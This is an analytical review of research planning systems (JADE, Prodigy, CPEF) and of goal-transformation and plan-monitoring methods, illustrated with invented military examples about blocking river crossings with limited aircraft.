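The third and fourth capabilities are the closest to the idea behind MI-CBP. The evaluators confirmed that the system supported suggestions and that users could connect forces to objectives, but the published results include no comparison of plans made with and without those features. Finishing within an hour was not one of the six capabilities.

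JADE received a technical rating of "blue", meaning ready for use. The warfighters rated it "yellow", meaning "jury's still out", and its overall rating was also yellow. The developers concluded from the exercise that JADE needed better support for low-level editing, which they had neglected because other tools already covered it.

The developers did not get data on unit readiness for the exercise, though they had listed it among the things needed to show everything JADE could do. Such data would show, for instance, that a chosen battalion was short of people or working equipment. Without it, the exercise could still test how well JADE built a plan from guidance and old cases. The gap matters particularly for changing goals, because the exercise was a poor test of what happens when the plan's forces turn out to be unavailable.

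### Trials with Pacific Command

Pacific Command was involved for longer. Many of JADE's features came from the requirements of the command's planners, who also helped build JADE's largest and most precise library, which covered operations other than war. The command wanted JADE to work inside a set of planning tools called Adaptive Course of Action (ACOA), whose sponsors aimed to halve the time needed for crisis planning.

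In this arrangement, the tools shared information through a central server. Another program, WebPlanner, recorded the tasks and preferred forces for a mission. JADE read these from the server, helped the user build a deployment plan (TPFDD) and saved it for the other tools to use.

Mulvehill and Caroli had expected JADE to get its first operational use in September 1999, in an exercise called Tempo Brave. The exercise took place that December, with JADE installed at the command's headquarters and aboard a Navy ship. When the ship had trouble with its other deployment tools, a trained operator used JADE to edit the plan. The resulting TPFDD went to headquarters, where the military's standard planning system imported it. This is useful evidence, from realistic conditions, that JADE worked as an editor and could exchange files with existing systems, but it is much weaker evidence for JADE's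 suggestions.

A year later, the developers demonstrated the whole set of tools to a working group of force planners. JADE downloaded goals from the server, retrieved force modules from its library, used them to create a TPFDD and saved the result. Mulvehill and colleagues report that the audience received the demonstration well. Pacific Command regarded the move to ACOA as a success and planned to use JADE again in a 2001 exercise. JADE still had to meet the Defense Department's software standards before full operational use.

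When the developers demonstrated JADE at Southern Command in 1999, the deployment planner there mainly wanted its reports on existing TPFDDs. These reports could show trends in the Hurricane Mitch deployment, for example, and did not require Prodigy to plan anything.

### What the developers learned from users

Mulvehill and colleagues most emphasized matching the system to the user's view of the work, including its vocabulary. They had overestimated how much typical users knew about deployment planning. Novices often could not interpret the codes in a TPFDD, so the developers wrote rules to translate many of them into English labels. They also spelled out the acronyms in the manuals and added references to military doctrine.

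The labels made force modules easier to understand, but planners rarely used them to search. They found ForMAT's search screen too complicated and preferred the simpler one in a tool they already knew. In exercises, novices tended to use JADE's Goal Editor, where they could make a query by clicking on phrases in the mission guidance.

The developers' example is a humanitarian mission to bring medical support and airlift to hurricane victims on the Hawaiian island of Kauai. Clicking on the relevant phrases produces five conditions: a humanitarian mission, a medical function, transport by air, a hurricane threat and Kauai as the destination. The query joins them with "and", but ForMAT treats this as "or", so it returns any module that satisfies at least one condition. It can also look for broader matches.

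This makes sense for a library of a few hundred modules, since requiring all five conditions might well return nothing. A medical unit from an earthquake in another country could be an excellent starting point for Kauai. ForMAT has relaxed the search but not the mission's goal, because the victims on Kauai still need medical support. The user could later lose sight of this distinction. If the best module in the list lacks airlift and the user copies it without adding any, the finished plan falls short of the original request even though no one decided to reduce the goal.

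Suggestions did help with searching. When a user accepted one, JADE could automatically run the search it implied, so the user did not have to compose a query. The developers found this successful, and users told them they liked it. This is modest evidence that people who would not use the search labels themselves could still benefit from them. To deal with the confusion about reusing plans, the developers encouraged each group to build a library for its own kind of mission. Pacific Command's planners could then choose among their own command's cases instead of a mixture from everywhere.

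### Prodigy's remaining role in JADE

The final version of JADE still included Prodigy, in a component called the Suggestions server. The server also contained the Front End and the rules and action descriptions that Prodigy needed. It monitored what the user was doing and used some of that information to offer reminders and advice. Prodigy could have generated an entire deployment plan, but JADE used it only for suggestions, and the user decided which forces would go where and when.

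Prodigy apparently still used its stored cases, because Mulvehill and colleagues describe it using information about previous plans to recommend force modules or the most similar past plan. It is harder to tell how much replay took place. They list replay among Prodigy's strategies, but none of the six suggestions visible in the Honduras example clearly depends on it. A much simpler program could have produced all six from a list of unmet goals and the mission's location. Their report also gives no example of JADE warning a user that a copied unit had lost its purpose, although such warnings were the main attraction of storing the rationale.

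Neither JADE report describes any automatic change of goals. The goals came from the mission guidance or from other planning tools, and Prodigy suggested ways to meet them. JADE could read goals, forces and orders from Pacific Command's shared server but could write back only deployment data. If a shortage of forces made an objective unrealistic, the staff would therefore have had to revise it outside JADE.

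## Detecting changes that affect a plan or its goals

JADE had no data on unit readiness in its main exercise. A planner connected to live reports would have too much data, because a headquarters receives far more news than any one plan depends on. Checking all of it would take a lot of computation, and a planner that reacted to every change might never finish. In 1998, Veloso and colleagues introduced "rationale-based monitors" to address this problem. As Prodigy plans, it sets up a check on each fact that bears on one of its decisions and does not monitor the rest.

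The robot Shakey was already keeping track of what its plans depended on in 1972, using "triangle tables" that Fritz (2005) describes in *Execution Monitoring*, a survey of the field. For each point in a plan, the table gave the facts that had to hold for the remaining steps to reach the goal. Shakey's program looked for the latest point whose facts all held and continued from there, so it could skip steps that had become unnecessary and repeat ones that had failed. Veloso and colleagues instead monitored the world during planning, before anyone had carried out a step, and also watched facts that had led the planner to pass over an alternative.

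### Which facts Prodigy watches

Prodigy's choices depend on the current state of the world. If two operators could achieve the same goal, it makes sense to prefer the one whose preconditions already hold. Prodigy also plans no steps for a precondition that is already true, and its choice of truck may depend on which trucks are parked near the cargo. If the world later changes, any of these choices could turn out to be wrong.

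Veloso and colleagues define three types of monitor:

- A **subgoal monitor** watches an ordinary precondition, which the planner could achieve by adding steps. An example is the plane being at the home base.
- A **usability-condition monitor** watches a condition that the planner has no means of changing. A helicopter may need clear weather to land, and no operator can produce it.
- A **quantified-condition monitor** watches the membership of a set. If an operator requires every package in Pittsburgh to be on a truck, this monitor fires when a package arrives or leaves.

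Each type of monitor can apply to the current plan or to an alternative that Prodigy considered but did not pursue. When a monitor fires, it gives a reason to consider adding steps to the plan, cutting steps from it, or switching to an alternative.

| What changes | Response if the current plan depends on it | Response if an alternative depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary precondition becomes false | Add or jump | None listed |
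| An ordinary precondition becomes true | Cut | Jump |
| A usability condition becomes false | Jump | None listed |
| A usability condition becomes true | None listed | Jump |
| A set grows | Add or jump | None listed |
| A set shrinks | Cut | Jump |

The last column lists only favorable changes. If an alternative becomes impossible while the current plan is still sound, the scheme does not respond, and Prodigy detects this only when it tries to use that alternative. A user relying on that alternative would probably want to know sooner.

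### How the monitors work during the search

Prodigy creates its monitors as part of the ordinary planning cycle:

1. When Prodigy adds a step to the tail plan (the part it builds backwards from the goal), it goes through the preconditions of that step and of the alternatives. Each precondition gets a subgoal monitor or a usability-condition monitor. A requirement about a whole set gets one monitor for the set and a subgoal monitor for each present member.
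2. At the end of the cycle, planning pauses while the program takes in any reported changes. A monitor fires if its fact is among them.
3. If Prodigy acts on the monitor, the program writes a control rule that sends the search back to the relevant decision. The rule for a jump works only once.

Users can reduce the overhead by having the program check for changes every few cycles instead.

The response also depends on how far planning has gone. If the affected step is still in the tail plan, Prodigy can drop the steps it no longer needs or add the newly unmet precondition to its list of things to achieve. If Prodigy has already applied the step and moved it to the head plan, it has to backtrack to the point just before it applied the step.

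### Planning to block a river

In Veloso and colleagues' air campaign example, the top-level goal is to make a river impassable. The operator for this goal requires destroying every crossing that troops could use, so Prodigy creates a subgoal for each known crossing.

Suppose, to add some invented details, that there is a north bridge and a south bridge. Prodigy can destroy a bridge with an air strike, which requires clear weather and an armed aircraft, or with a missile, which requires a launcher within range. The weather is clear and the aircraft are armed, but the launcher is too far away, so Prodigy chooses two air strikes. It now monitors the set of crossings, the weather over each bridge and the state of the aircraft. It also monitors the launcher's position, because it would have considered the missile usable if the launcher had been within range.

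Several reports then arrive while Prodigy is still planning:

- **Engineers have built a pontoon bridge.** The set of crossings has grown, so Prodigy adds the subgoal of destroying the new bridge and plans a third strike. Without the monitor, the finished plan would leave the river passable.
- **A flood has swept away the south bridge.** Prodigy can cut the strike on it, but has to keep a tanker aircraft that was also going to refuel the other strikes.
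- **Fog has covered the north bridge.** No operator can clear fog, so Prodigy jumps to the missile and plans to move the launcher within range.
- **A bridge over a different river has collapsed.** None of Prodigy's decisions depended on that bridge, so no monitor fires.

The right response is less obvious if the weather stays clear and the launcher moves within range for some other reason. The monitor on the missile option fires, signaling a possible jump to that option, but the air strike would still work. Veloso and colleagues treated deciding whether to jump as a separate stage, which they called deliberation, and were still developing methods for it. Their planner also ignored differences in the cost of actions, so it had little basis for choosing between two workable options.

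Even the jump in response to fog may be a mistake, since the fog could lift before the strike is due. Fritz describes a method that Craig Boutilier published in 2000 for handling such uncertainty. It weighs the effort of checking a condition, the chance of a false reading and the chance that a failed condition will recover in time. For instance, a traffic jam on a road that a driver won't reach for hours may not justify a new route. The method needs estimates of these probabilities and of how good the best alternative is at each point. Fritz points out that it doesn't monitor the alternatives. The 1998 work does, but it has no developed method for deciding when to switch.

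### What the experiments tested

Veloso and colleagues describe their experiments as preliminary. The first used an artificial problem in which the planner had to achieve a condition *g₁*. The operator for *g₁* required *g₂*, the operator for *g₂* required *g₃*, and so on through a chain of *n* operators. Another operator, which had no preconditions, achieved the last condition. Every operator in the chain also needed either of two resources to be ready. Only the first resource was ready at the start, but the planner could prepare the second.

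The experimenters varied *n* from 1 to 30. After 0, 10 or 20 planning steps, they made *g₂* true and the second resource ready. Prodigy could then achieve *g₁* in a single step instead of working through the whole chain.

Planning time increased with *n* when the world did not change. Prodigy found a plan faster when it used monitors and the world changed during planning. The saving was smaller when the change came later, because Prodigy had already done more of the work.

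This is good evidence that the mechanism works, but the change was close to the best case, since it made nearly the entire chain unnecessary. The experiment also does not isolate the benefit of watching alternatives. The first resource was still ready when *g₂* became true, so Prodigy could have kept it, cut the rest of the chain and ended up with an equally short plan.

The second experiment tested correctness. Both resources were ready at the start, and the planner had no way to prepare either one. When the experimenters took away the first resource during planning, Prodigy with monitors switched to the second and produced a correct plan of the same length. Without monitors, it produced a plan that relied on the missing resource.

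The third set of tests included the river problem. Prodigy correctly added a subgoal when a new crossing appeared, and dropped its planning for a crossing that went out of use. The paper gives no timings for these tests.

All of these comparisons were with a planner that did no monitoring. However, the main argument for rationale-based monitors is that they take less work than watching everything. Testing that would have required a comparison with a planner that took in every change, or one that checked its finished plan and started again if necessary. Veloso and colleagues found the effort of sensing insignificant in their small problems, but thought it might matter with many monitors, and were working on ways to rank them.

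Dannenhauer and Cox (2017), in *Rationale-Based Visual Planning Monitors for Cognitive Systems*, later found much the same pattern when they added monitors to SHOP, a different planner that breaks tasks into smaller ones. In their simulated problem, a block was on fire and the extinguisher was inside the bottom block of a tower 10 to 100 blocks high, so the planner had to plan to unstack the tower first. If the fire went out by itself after 10 planning steps, the planner finished in 20 steps whatever the tower's height. If the fire went out later, the monitors saved fewer steps. These monitors covered only the preconditions of steps in the current plan, so the experiment provides no evidence for watching alternatives.

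### SRI's continuous planner

SRI International was working on a similar problem at the same time. *JFACC Continuous Planning and Execution* (Myers 2000) describes its Continuous Planning and Execution Framework (CPEF), which could produce an air superiority plan with several thousand elements in less than a minute. CPEF then collected, from the reasons for the plan's steps, the conditions that might change and that no earlier step would bring about. These became its "assumption monitors".

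CPEF's developers specified in advance which conditions to monitor and how the program should respond. The program could alert the user, repair the plan or start a standard procedure. The developers had therefore used fixed rules to make some of the judgments that Veloso and colleagues left to deliberation.

In one demonstration, the original plan included no defenses for the aircraft carrier *Kennedy* because it faced no known threat. Intelligence then reported Exocet missiles at an airbase within striking range. This triggered the monitor, and CPEF added a defensive air patrol in about a minute. Prodigy responds to a new river crossing in much the same way.

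CPEF also monitored plans during execution, which in practice was simulated. Good planners include spare missions, so CPEF did not treat every failed mission as a reason to change the plan. Several failures in the same group of missions could trigger a repair, and a commander could declare a plan inadequate even if every mission had succeeded. When an attempt to break through enemy air defenses failed in the demonstration, the user could ignore the failure, let CPEF repair the plan, or advise it on the repair. In the demonstration script, the user advised CPEF to break through in two places.

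To repair a plan, CPEF removed everything below the failed objective and looked for another way to achieve it. If there was none, it tried again from the objective one level up. It aimed to change as little of the plan as possible because redirecting forces is costly. Fritz objects that a planner should represent such costs explicitly and look for the best plan, instead of assuming that the smallest change costs the least. Myers listed the cost of switching plans as a subject for future work.

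CPEF has less experimental support than Prodigy's monitors. SRI built the simulator partly to measure how quickly and effectively different repair methods worked, but the program ended early, in December 1998, before SRI ran those experiments.

### When no plan is left for the goal

None of Prodigy's responses changes the top-level goal. Destroying the pontoon bridge is a new subgoal that lengthens the plan, but the user's goal is still to make the river impassable. CPEF's repairs could replace intermediate objectives, such as breaking through in a particular sector. But Myers counts a repaired plan as correct only if it would still achieve the original goals.

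Most changes leave some way to achieve the goal. If there are fewer crossings or an alternative becomes easier, the existing plan still works. A change is serious when the current plan loses something it needs and the planner can neither restore it nor switch to an alternative.

A lost resource can have this effect, as when the only plane in the small airlift problem breaks down. The monitor on the plane fires, but adding steps helps only if Prodigy has an operator for repairing or borrowing a plane, and jumping helps only if the missile battery can travel some other way. If the home base had a second plane, Prodigy would only need to switch planes.

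New intelligence can also rule out every plan, even if the planner's own forces are unaffected. Suppose reconnaissance finds a tunnel under the river that no available weapon can destroy. The tunnel is added to the set of crossings, so the goal becomes unachievable even if the forces can destroy every bridge. A host country could have the same effect by closing its airspace, which would make a usability condition false for every flight.

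CPEF would have been poor at recognizing a shortage of aircraft because its knowledge base lacked detailed resource requirements. Its developers left them out deliberately, since they had first built the knowledge base for a system that handled such requirements with a separate scheduling program. Myers saw that CPEF might produce detailed plans that the available forces could not support, and proposed adding rough estimates of the resources needed.

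Prodigy's monitors can identify the condition that failed, but they can't establish that the goal is now impossible. By default, Prodigy searches only to a limited depth, so it may miss a plan that exists. An unavailable plane may also be back in service tomorrow. A planner that dropped its goal (a "retraction") as soon as the search failed could easily give up too early. Veloso and colleagues mention Cox and Veloso's goal transformations as a refinement of their own plan changes, but do not say when a planner should use them.

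A goal can also lose its purpose while a good plan for it still exists. Suppose the user wants the river blocked to stop an advancing army, and the army withdraws. The bridges, aircraft and weather have not changed, so no monitor fires, and Prodigy finishes a correct plan to destroy bridges that no longer need to be destroyed. Its monitors are based on the reasons for its own decisions, and the user gave it the top-level goal without a reason. *Explanation-based Goal Monitors for Autonomous Agents* (Dannenhauer, Molineaux and Cox, 2019) later introduced monitors for goals themselves. These are for agents that form a goal in response to an unexpected event, and they use an explanation of what may have caused the event.

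## The set of goal transformations and the conditions for using each

When a planner cannot achieve its goal, most of the goals it could substitute would be useless to the person who set the original. Cox and Veloso's 1998 taxonomy limits the choice to a short list of transformations, most of which change one part of a goal in one direction. The definitions below follow Cox's shorter 2016 restatement, which may omit some of the original detail.

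A transformation can change a goal's predicate, change one of its arguments, or add or remove a whole goal. In the goal "a missile battery is at the forward base", the predicate is the relation "is at", and the arguments are the two things it relates, the battery and the base. Cox describes such a change as a movement through a space of possible goals. *Mixed-Initiative Goal Manipulation* (Cox and Zhang, 2007) describes planning in general the same way, with users moving goals through a "hyperspace" until the available resources balance the constraints of a changing environment.

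### The spaces a goal can move through

A type hierarchy runs from narrow categories to broad ones. A Patriot battery is a kind of missile battery, which is a kind of air defense unit. Relations also form hierarchies. A bridge can be unusable because it is down or because it is mined, so "unusable" is a broader relation than "down." In a simple hierarchy, each entry has one parent and often several children, so a planner only has to choose a branch when moving down.

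An ordered set is a list of ranked values, such as intact, damaged and down. A number line orders quantities such as battalions, days or kilometers. A goal can move in only two directions on either one, but moving it along a number line also requires choosing a step size. If four battalions can't reach the base by day 10, the planner could try for day 11 or day 20.

A part-whole structure breaks a thing into components, such as an airbase's runways, fuel stores and control tower. Moving to a part is different from moving to a narrower type, because a runway is not a kind of airbase. Replacing the goal "the airbase is unusable" with "the runway is unusable" preserves most of the goal's purpose if the base flies only jets, but very little if it flies helicopters. Cox's restatement includes part-whole structures among the spaces but does not name a move through one. The nearest equivalent would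 be to split the goal into one goal per component and then drop some of them.

### The ten transformations

The restatement gives full conditions only for generalization, specialization and identity, and the condition for identity is trivial. The other conditions in the table follow from the definitions, and the examples are invented.

| Transformation | What it changes | When it applies | Example |
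|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The predicate, to a broader one | A broader relation exists and resources are short | "The bridge is down" becomes "the bridge is unusable" |
| Specialization | The predicate, to a narrower one | A narrower relation exists and there are spare resources | "The bridge is unusable" becomes "the bridge is down" |
| Abstraction | An argument, to a broader type | A broader type exists and the narrower one is unavailable | "A Patriot battery is at the base" becomes "an air defense unit is at the base" |
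| Concretion | An argument, to a narrower type | A narrower type exists and the user needs or can afford it | "An air defense unit is at the base" becomes "a Patriot battery is at the base" |
| Erosion | A value, down an ordered scale | A lower value exists and the present one is out of reach | "Four battalions are at the base" becomes "three battalions are at the base" |
| Escalation | A value, up an ordered scale | A higher value exists and there are spare resources or a greater threat | "Three battalions are at the base" becomes "four battalions are at the base" |
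| Substitution | The form of the goal, but not its meaning | The planner can work better with an equivalent goal | "Neither bridge is open" becomes "the north bridge is not open and the south bridge is not open" |
| Insertion | The set of goals, by adding one | A new need arises | Add "the airfield has air defenses" after a report of enemy missiles |
| Retraction | The set of goals, by dropping one | A goal is impossible or no longer has a purpose | Drop "the river is impassable" after the enemy army withdraws |
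| Identity | Nothing | Always | Keep "the river is impassable" |

Identity may look redundant, but it allows the planner to represent a decision to leave the goal alone.

Cox and Veloso report that they implemented several of these transformations in Prodigy, but their abstract doesn't name them, so any given row of the table may describe a working part of the program or only an entry in the taxonomy. The abstract says the set deals particularly with changes in resources, so the most likely candidates are erosion, generalization and other ways of making a goal less demanding.

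Prodigy's ordinary search already did something similar to insertion and retraction. Cox counts the subgoals a planner adds for an unmet precondition as a kind of insertion, and he treats a cut that a monitor suggests as equivalent to a retraction. But the planner creates those subgoals itself, whereas the 1998 proposal let the program change the goals the user had supplied.

### Which changes make a goal easier

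A planner short of resources needs an easier goal, one that more final states satisfy. Let *S(g)* be the set of final states that satisfy goal *g*. If *S(g)* ⊆ *S(g′)*, then every plan that achieves *g* also achieves the new goal *g′*, and some plans that use fewer resources may achieve *g′* as well. Generalization meets this condition because any state that satisfies the narrower relation also satisfies the broader one. Retraction meets it because a state that satisfies three goals also satisfies any two of them. Specialization and insertion instead shrink the set of satisfying states.

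Abstraction is less dependable. It makes a goal easier when the goal is about *some* member of a type, such as having some missile battery at the base, but harder when the goal is about *every* member. The river problem required every crossing to be out of action. If a planner starts with "every bridge is down" and broadens "bridge" to "crossing", it must also put fords and ferries out of action. Narrowing the type, perhaps to bridges that can carry tanks, would make the goal easier. If a planner always moved up the hierarchy when it ran short of aircraft, it would therefore make goals like this one harder.

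The effect of erosion depends on whether the goal specifies a minimum or an exact value. If "three battalions are at the base" means at least three, the planner can still send a fourth. If it means exactly three, the old and new goals have no final state in common, and the planner could not send a fourth battalion even if it found room for one. Similarly, a planner whose goal is for a bridge to be "damaged" might treat its complete collapse as a failure.

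Substitution should leave *S(g)* unchanged, and logical equivalence guarantees that it does. The example in the table uses De Morgan's law, and this substitution could help if the planner's operators only match goals about one bridge at a time. Cox also allows semantic equivalence, which depends on what the terms mean and can depend on facts about the world. For example, "the army cannot cross" and "both bridges are down" are equivalent only while there is no other way over the river. If engineers build a pontoon bridge after the substitution, the planner can still achieve its new goal, but doing so won't stop the army from crossing.

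### What prompts a change of goal

Cox gives two cases that call for a goal transformation. In the first, the planner detects a change in the world that requires an adjustment, either during planning or during execution. In the second, the planner cannot solve the problem because it lacks known resources.

In his example of a sensed change, the goal is to secure a town center, but the battlefield has shifted to an adjacent location. The forces may still be able to secure the old location, but that would no longer help. The new goal, securing the adjacent location, is neither broader nor narrower than the old one, so no single transformation in the table clearly produces it. A planner could abstract "the town center" to "some place in the district" and then make the goal concrete again at the new location. It could also retract the old goal and insert the new one, but those two steps can turn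 any goal into any other, so a planner that uses them freely gets no guidance from the taxonomy about which goals are similar.

Whether there are enough aircraft depends on the plan, so a program can't reliably detect a shortage by counting them. Suppose the goal is to have four battalions at the base by day 10, and two planes can each carry one battalion. A program that only counted capacity would reduce the goal to two battalions, but the planes can deliver all four if each has time for two trips. The definition of generalization requires that resources for the goal be limited, but it doesn't specify how to test this. Searching for a plan is a better test than counting, but it takes longer and can still wrongly indicate a shortage if the search has a depth limit.

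The word "known" also matters because a planner can count only the resources in its data. If another base has two more planes that nobody has entered, the program will find the same shortage as if they didn't exist. It could then lower a goal that the staff could have kept by calling the other base.

### How a planner represents and selects a transformation

Cox represents a transformation in much the same way as a planning operator. It has a name, a goal to act on, a set of preconditions and a result. An operator changes the state of the world, whereas a transformation changes the goal. Generalization has three preconditions:

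1. The goal's predicate is in the hierarchy of relations, and its arguments are objects of the right type.
2. The hierarchy has a usable broader relation directly above the predicate.
3. Resources for the present goal are limited.

The new goal is the same except that the broader relation replaces the old one. Specialization requires a narrower relation and surplus resources. Its formal definition also excludes any narrower relation at the bottom of the hierarchy. This looks like a mistake, because if nothing lies below "down", a planner that had weakened "down" to "unusable" could never return to "down".

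In the 1998 work, goals were transformed within Prodigy. The extended planner could automatically select transformations in response to changes in the world, then solve the new problem. Cox later used a planner that breaks tasks into smaller ones to compare two places for transforming goals.

One option is to build the goal transformation into the planner's methods. A method checks whether a resource is available and takes a less demanding branch if it isn't. The planner then needs no extra reasoning cycle, but whoever writes the methods has to foresee the shortage and include the alternative.

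The other option is to wait until the planner fails or issues a warning. A separate layer of reasoning then transforms the goal and returns it to the planner. This requires at least one failed or interrupted attempt, but it works with any planner. It also makes the change of goal explicit, which is a considerable advantage for a user who needs to review the result. A planner that changes the goal within its own methods could return a plan for two battalions without indicating that the user had asked for four.

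Cox's method for choosing among several transformations is much less developed. In the 2016 version, the planner checks each transformation on the list in order and keeps those whose preconditions hold for the current goal and state. It then applies them in sequence, each to the result of the one before. Insertion is an exception, since it adds a goal alongside the changed one.

This is safe with the short list in Cox's example, which contains only generalization, specialization and identity. Resources can't be both limited and in surplus, so at most one of the three changes anything. With a longer list, if a shortage of planes met the preconditions for both erosion and retraction, the planner would reduce four battalions to three and then drop the goal altogether, even if it could have moved three. Cox left a fuller selection method to future research, along with the question of when to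 change the goal instead of the plan.

### Changing the goal as little as possible

According to Cox, a robust planner should use transformations conservatively, altering its goal only enough to compensate for the change in the world. Otherwise, Cox argues, it could escape every difficulty by retracting all its goals, since the empty plan satisfies an empty set of goals.

The rule needs a measure of how far a goal has moved, and the taxonomy doesn't provide one. A count of steps would depend on how finely someone had drawn the hierarchy or scale. Adding "badly damaged" between "damaged" and "down" doubles the distance between them, though the bridge is unchanged. Steps in different spaces also can't be compared, since a single step might mean a day's delay, one battalion fewer or a bridge left standing.

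Counting the final states that satisfy each goal avoids this dependence on steps, but can still give a bad answer. Suppose each of two bridges can end up intact, damaged or down, so there are nine possible final states. The user wants both bridges down to stop a column of tanks. Bringing a bridge down takes two air strikes. Damaging it takes only one and is enough to stop tanks. The available aircraft can make only two strikes.

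| Goal | Steps from the original | Final states that satisfy it | Strikes needed | Could tanks still cross? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bridges are down | 0 | 1 | 4 | No |
| The north bridge is down (south bridge dropped) | 1 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Both bridges are at least damaged | 2 | 4 | 2 | No |

By either count, dropping the south bridge is a smaller change than damaging both bridges, but it leaves the tanks a way across. Damaging both achieves the user's purpose.

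Comparing the sets of final states does not rank the two easier goals either, because neither set contains the other. A planner could instead try to preserve as much of the old plan as possible, as SRI's CPEF did when it repaired plans. The two goals tie on this measure here, since each removes two of the four strikes.

Making the right choice requires information about how much the user values the results. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, had already argued that goals are an inadequate basis for choosing what to do. They considered the utilities of decision theory more adequate, though without many of the computational advantages of goals. Utilities are numbers that express how strongly someone prefers each outcome. With them, a planner could look for the achievable goal that loses the least value. In the bridge example, a high value on stopping the tanks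 would lead the planner to damage both bridges.

Someone would have to supply those numbers, which could be difficult for a large campaign. Once the planner had them, it would have little use for the minimal-change rule, because similarity to the old goal is mainly a way to estimate what the user would accept when the planner has no data on the user's preferences. The estimate is reasonable in many cases, since someone who asked for four battalions will probably prefer three to an unrelated operation. It is least reliable where a small change crosses a threshold that the planner has no information about.

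### How small steps can lose the commander's purpose

Suppose a commander asks for four battalions at a forward base that needs at least three to hold off an expected attack. The planner is given the number four but not the reason for it. A plane breaks down, and the planner erodes the goal to three battalions. The next day another plane breaks down, and it erodes the goal to two. Each change is the smallest available. The first removes the commander's margin of safety, while the second puts two battalions at a base they can't hold, which might be worse than sending none.

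This can happen because Cox's model computes each new goal from the current goal and the current state. The new goal replaces the old one on the planner's list of goals, so the next change starts from there. Unless the program also stores the original, it has no record that a goal of two battalions began as four. The hierarchy is only a loose limit, because generalization can continue until no broader relations are left. By then "the bridge is down" might have become "the bridge is affected", which a single crater would satisfy.

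When more resources become available, applying the opposite transformation doesn't always restore the planner's original goal. If the planner broadens "a Patriot battery" to "an air defense unit" during a shortage, concretion might later lead it to a short-range gun battery, because the broader goal doesn't record which kind of unit the user wanted. Escalation could also raise the number of battalions past four if enough planes became available.

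The planner could prevent some of this drift by keeping the user's original goal, comparing each proposed goal with it, and limiting the total change. Shaikh and Goodrich describe a related approach to robot navigation in *Intent-based Robotic Path-Replanning*. The human's intent includes expectations about which performance objectives a path will satisfy. A mathematical model determines when the robot has to replan because changes in the environment have made the planned path drift from that intent. Since the path is judged against what the human wanted, it could fail even if each change was small.

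A limit on the total change would still count losing the fourth battalion and losing the third as equal steps. To recognize that losing the third matters more, the planner needs to know what the number of battalions is meant to achieve. In an air campaign, this purpose may be one level up in the hierarchy of objectives. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes David Deptula, an advocate of planning air campaigns around their intended effects, as arguing that this focus lets planners consider different ways to accomplish the same goal with fewer resources.

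Stopping the tanks is an effect in this sense, and destroying both bridges is one way to achieve it. If the planner's goal had been "the tanks cannot cross" from the start, it could have switched from destroying the bridges to damaging them by changing its plan, without a goal transformation. It would also have rejected the option that left one bridge open.

Moving up a level helps only if the higher objective is still achievable. If there were too few aircraft even to damage both bridges, the planner would have to weaken the objective "the tanks cannot cross", which would require information about why the commander wanted to stop them.

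## A campaign with too few aircraft, worked through and tested

This invented example extends Prodigy's river problem to a campaign with too few aircraft. Three rivers (west, central and east) have two bridges each. Each air unit can destroy one bridge, after which it takes no further part in the campaign. The commander wants to make all three rivers impassable, which requires destroying all six bridges, but there are only five air units.

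A planner with fixed goals treats blocking all three rivers as one goal. Blocking only two doesn't achieve it, so the planner returns no plan. Reaching that result may also take a while, since a search that treats the units as different could try 720 assignments of units to bridges before failing.

A planner that can change its goals has two obvious options. It can drop the goal for the east river (a retraction) and use four units on the other two rivers. Or it can weaken that goal from "impassable" to "movement restricted" (a generalization), which is true if at least one of the river's bridges is down. The fifth unit is enough for that. Suppose each impassable river scores 1 and each restricted river scores 0.5.

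| Goal | Units used | Final states that satisfy it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three rivers impassable | No plan | 1 of 64 | 0 |
| West and central impassable, east dropped | 4 | 4 of 64 | 2 |
| West and central impassable, east restricted | 5 | 3 of 64 | 2.5 |

Each of the six bridges ends up either standing or down, so there are 64 possible final states. The one state that satisfies the original goal also satisfies the weakened goal, and all three states that satisfy the weakened goal also satisfy the goal with the east river dropped. Weakening the goal therefore gives up less than dropping the east river, even if a restricted river is worth little, unless the commander has a better use for the fifth unit or wants the east bridges intact for a later advance.

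### The value of a restricted river

If a restricted river is worth *v* instead of 0.5, the weakened plan scores 2 + *v*, which ranges from 2 to 3. Choosing *v* requires facts that are not in the goal. Suppose 600 enemy vehicles are approaching the east river and each bridge can carry 100 an hour. They need three hours to cross by two bridges and six hours by one. If the defenders need five hours to get ready, the delay could decide the battle, so *v* should be close to 1. But *v* should be close to 0 if they need two days, because the delay would then hardly matter.

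With five units, *v* affects only the size of the gain. With four, it also determines which plan is best, because the planner can either block two rivers completely or block one and restrict the other two.

| Value of a restricted river | Five units: two blocked, one restricted | Four units: two blocked | Four units: one blocked, two restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 2 | 1.5 |
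| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2.75 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The two plans for four units tie at 0.5 because each unit adds half a point, whether it starts on a new river or finishes one already started. Below 0.5 the planner should concentrate its units, and above 0.5 it should spread them out. At a value of 1, four units are enough for the full score of 3, even though two of the rivers still have a bridge standing.

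The score also gives no value to keeping the fifth unit in reserve. *GRAVITAS* (2019), which presents a planning framework for autonomous systems, measures the rewards for goals and the resources they consume on the same scale. The planner then looks for the plan with the highest total and need not visit every position. *GRAVITAS* warns that a planner meant to save resources may do only the minimum if the rewards for doing more are too small. In the river campaign, a commander might value having one unit in reserve at 0.6. Dropping the east river would then score higher than weakening its goal, 2.6 to 2.5.

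Adding up the scores assumes that each river's value is independent of the others. If the three rivers cross three different roads to the same city, an army can take whichever road is open, so blocking two rivers may achieve little. If all three cross the same road, blocking more than one adds nothing. Wellman and Doyle found a more general form of this problem when they defined goals in terms of preferences, because only some of the operations that planners commonly perform on goals remained valid.

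### A report of a seventh bridge

Suppose that before any aircraft take off, reconnaissance finds a seventh bridge. Prodigy's monitors would respond to the report, as they did with the pontoon bridge. The original goal now needs seven units, so a planner with fixed goals still scores 0. If six units had been available, the seventh bridge would have cut that planner's score from 3 to 0. A planner that could weaken one goal would still have scored 2.5.

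If the new bridge is on the east river, the two plans for five units stay the same and still score 2 and 2.5. But the weakened plan now leaves two of the river's three bridges open, instead of one of two, and the score doesn't reflect the difference. A stricter definition of "restricted", such as at most one open bridge, would require a second unit for the east river, so no plan could score more than 2.

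A new bridge on the west river means that river now takes three units to block, which causes more trouble for the weakened plan. The planner that dropped the east river has a unit to spare, so it can add a strike on the new bridge and still block two rivers. The planner that weakened the east river's goal gained its extra half point by committing all five units, so it has no reserve now that it needs six.

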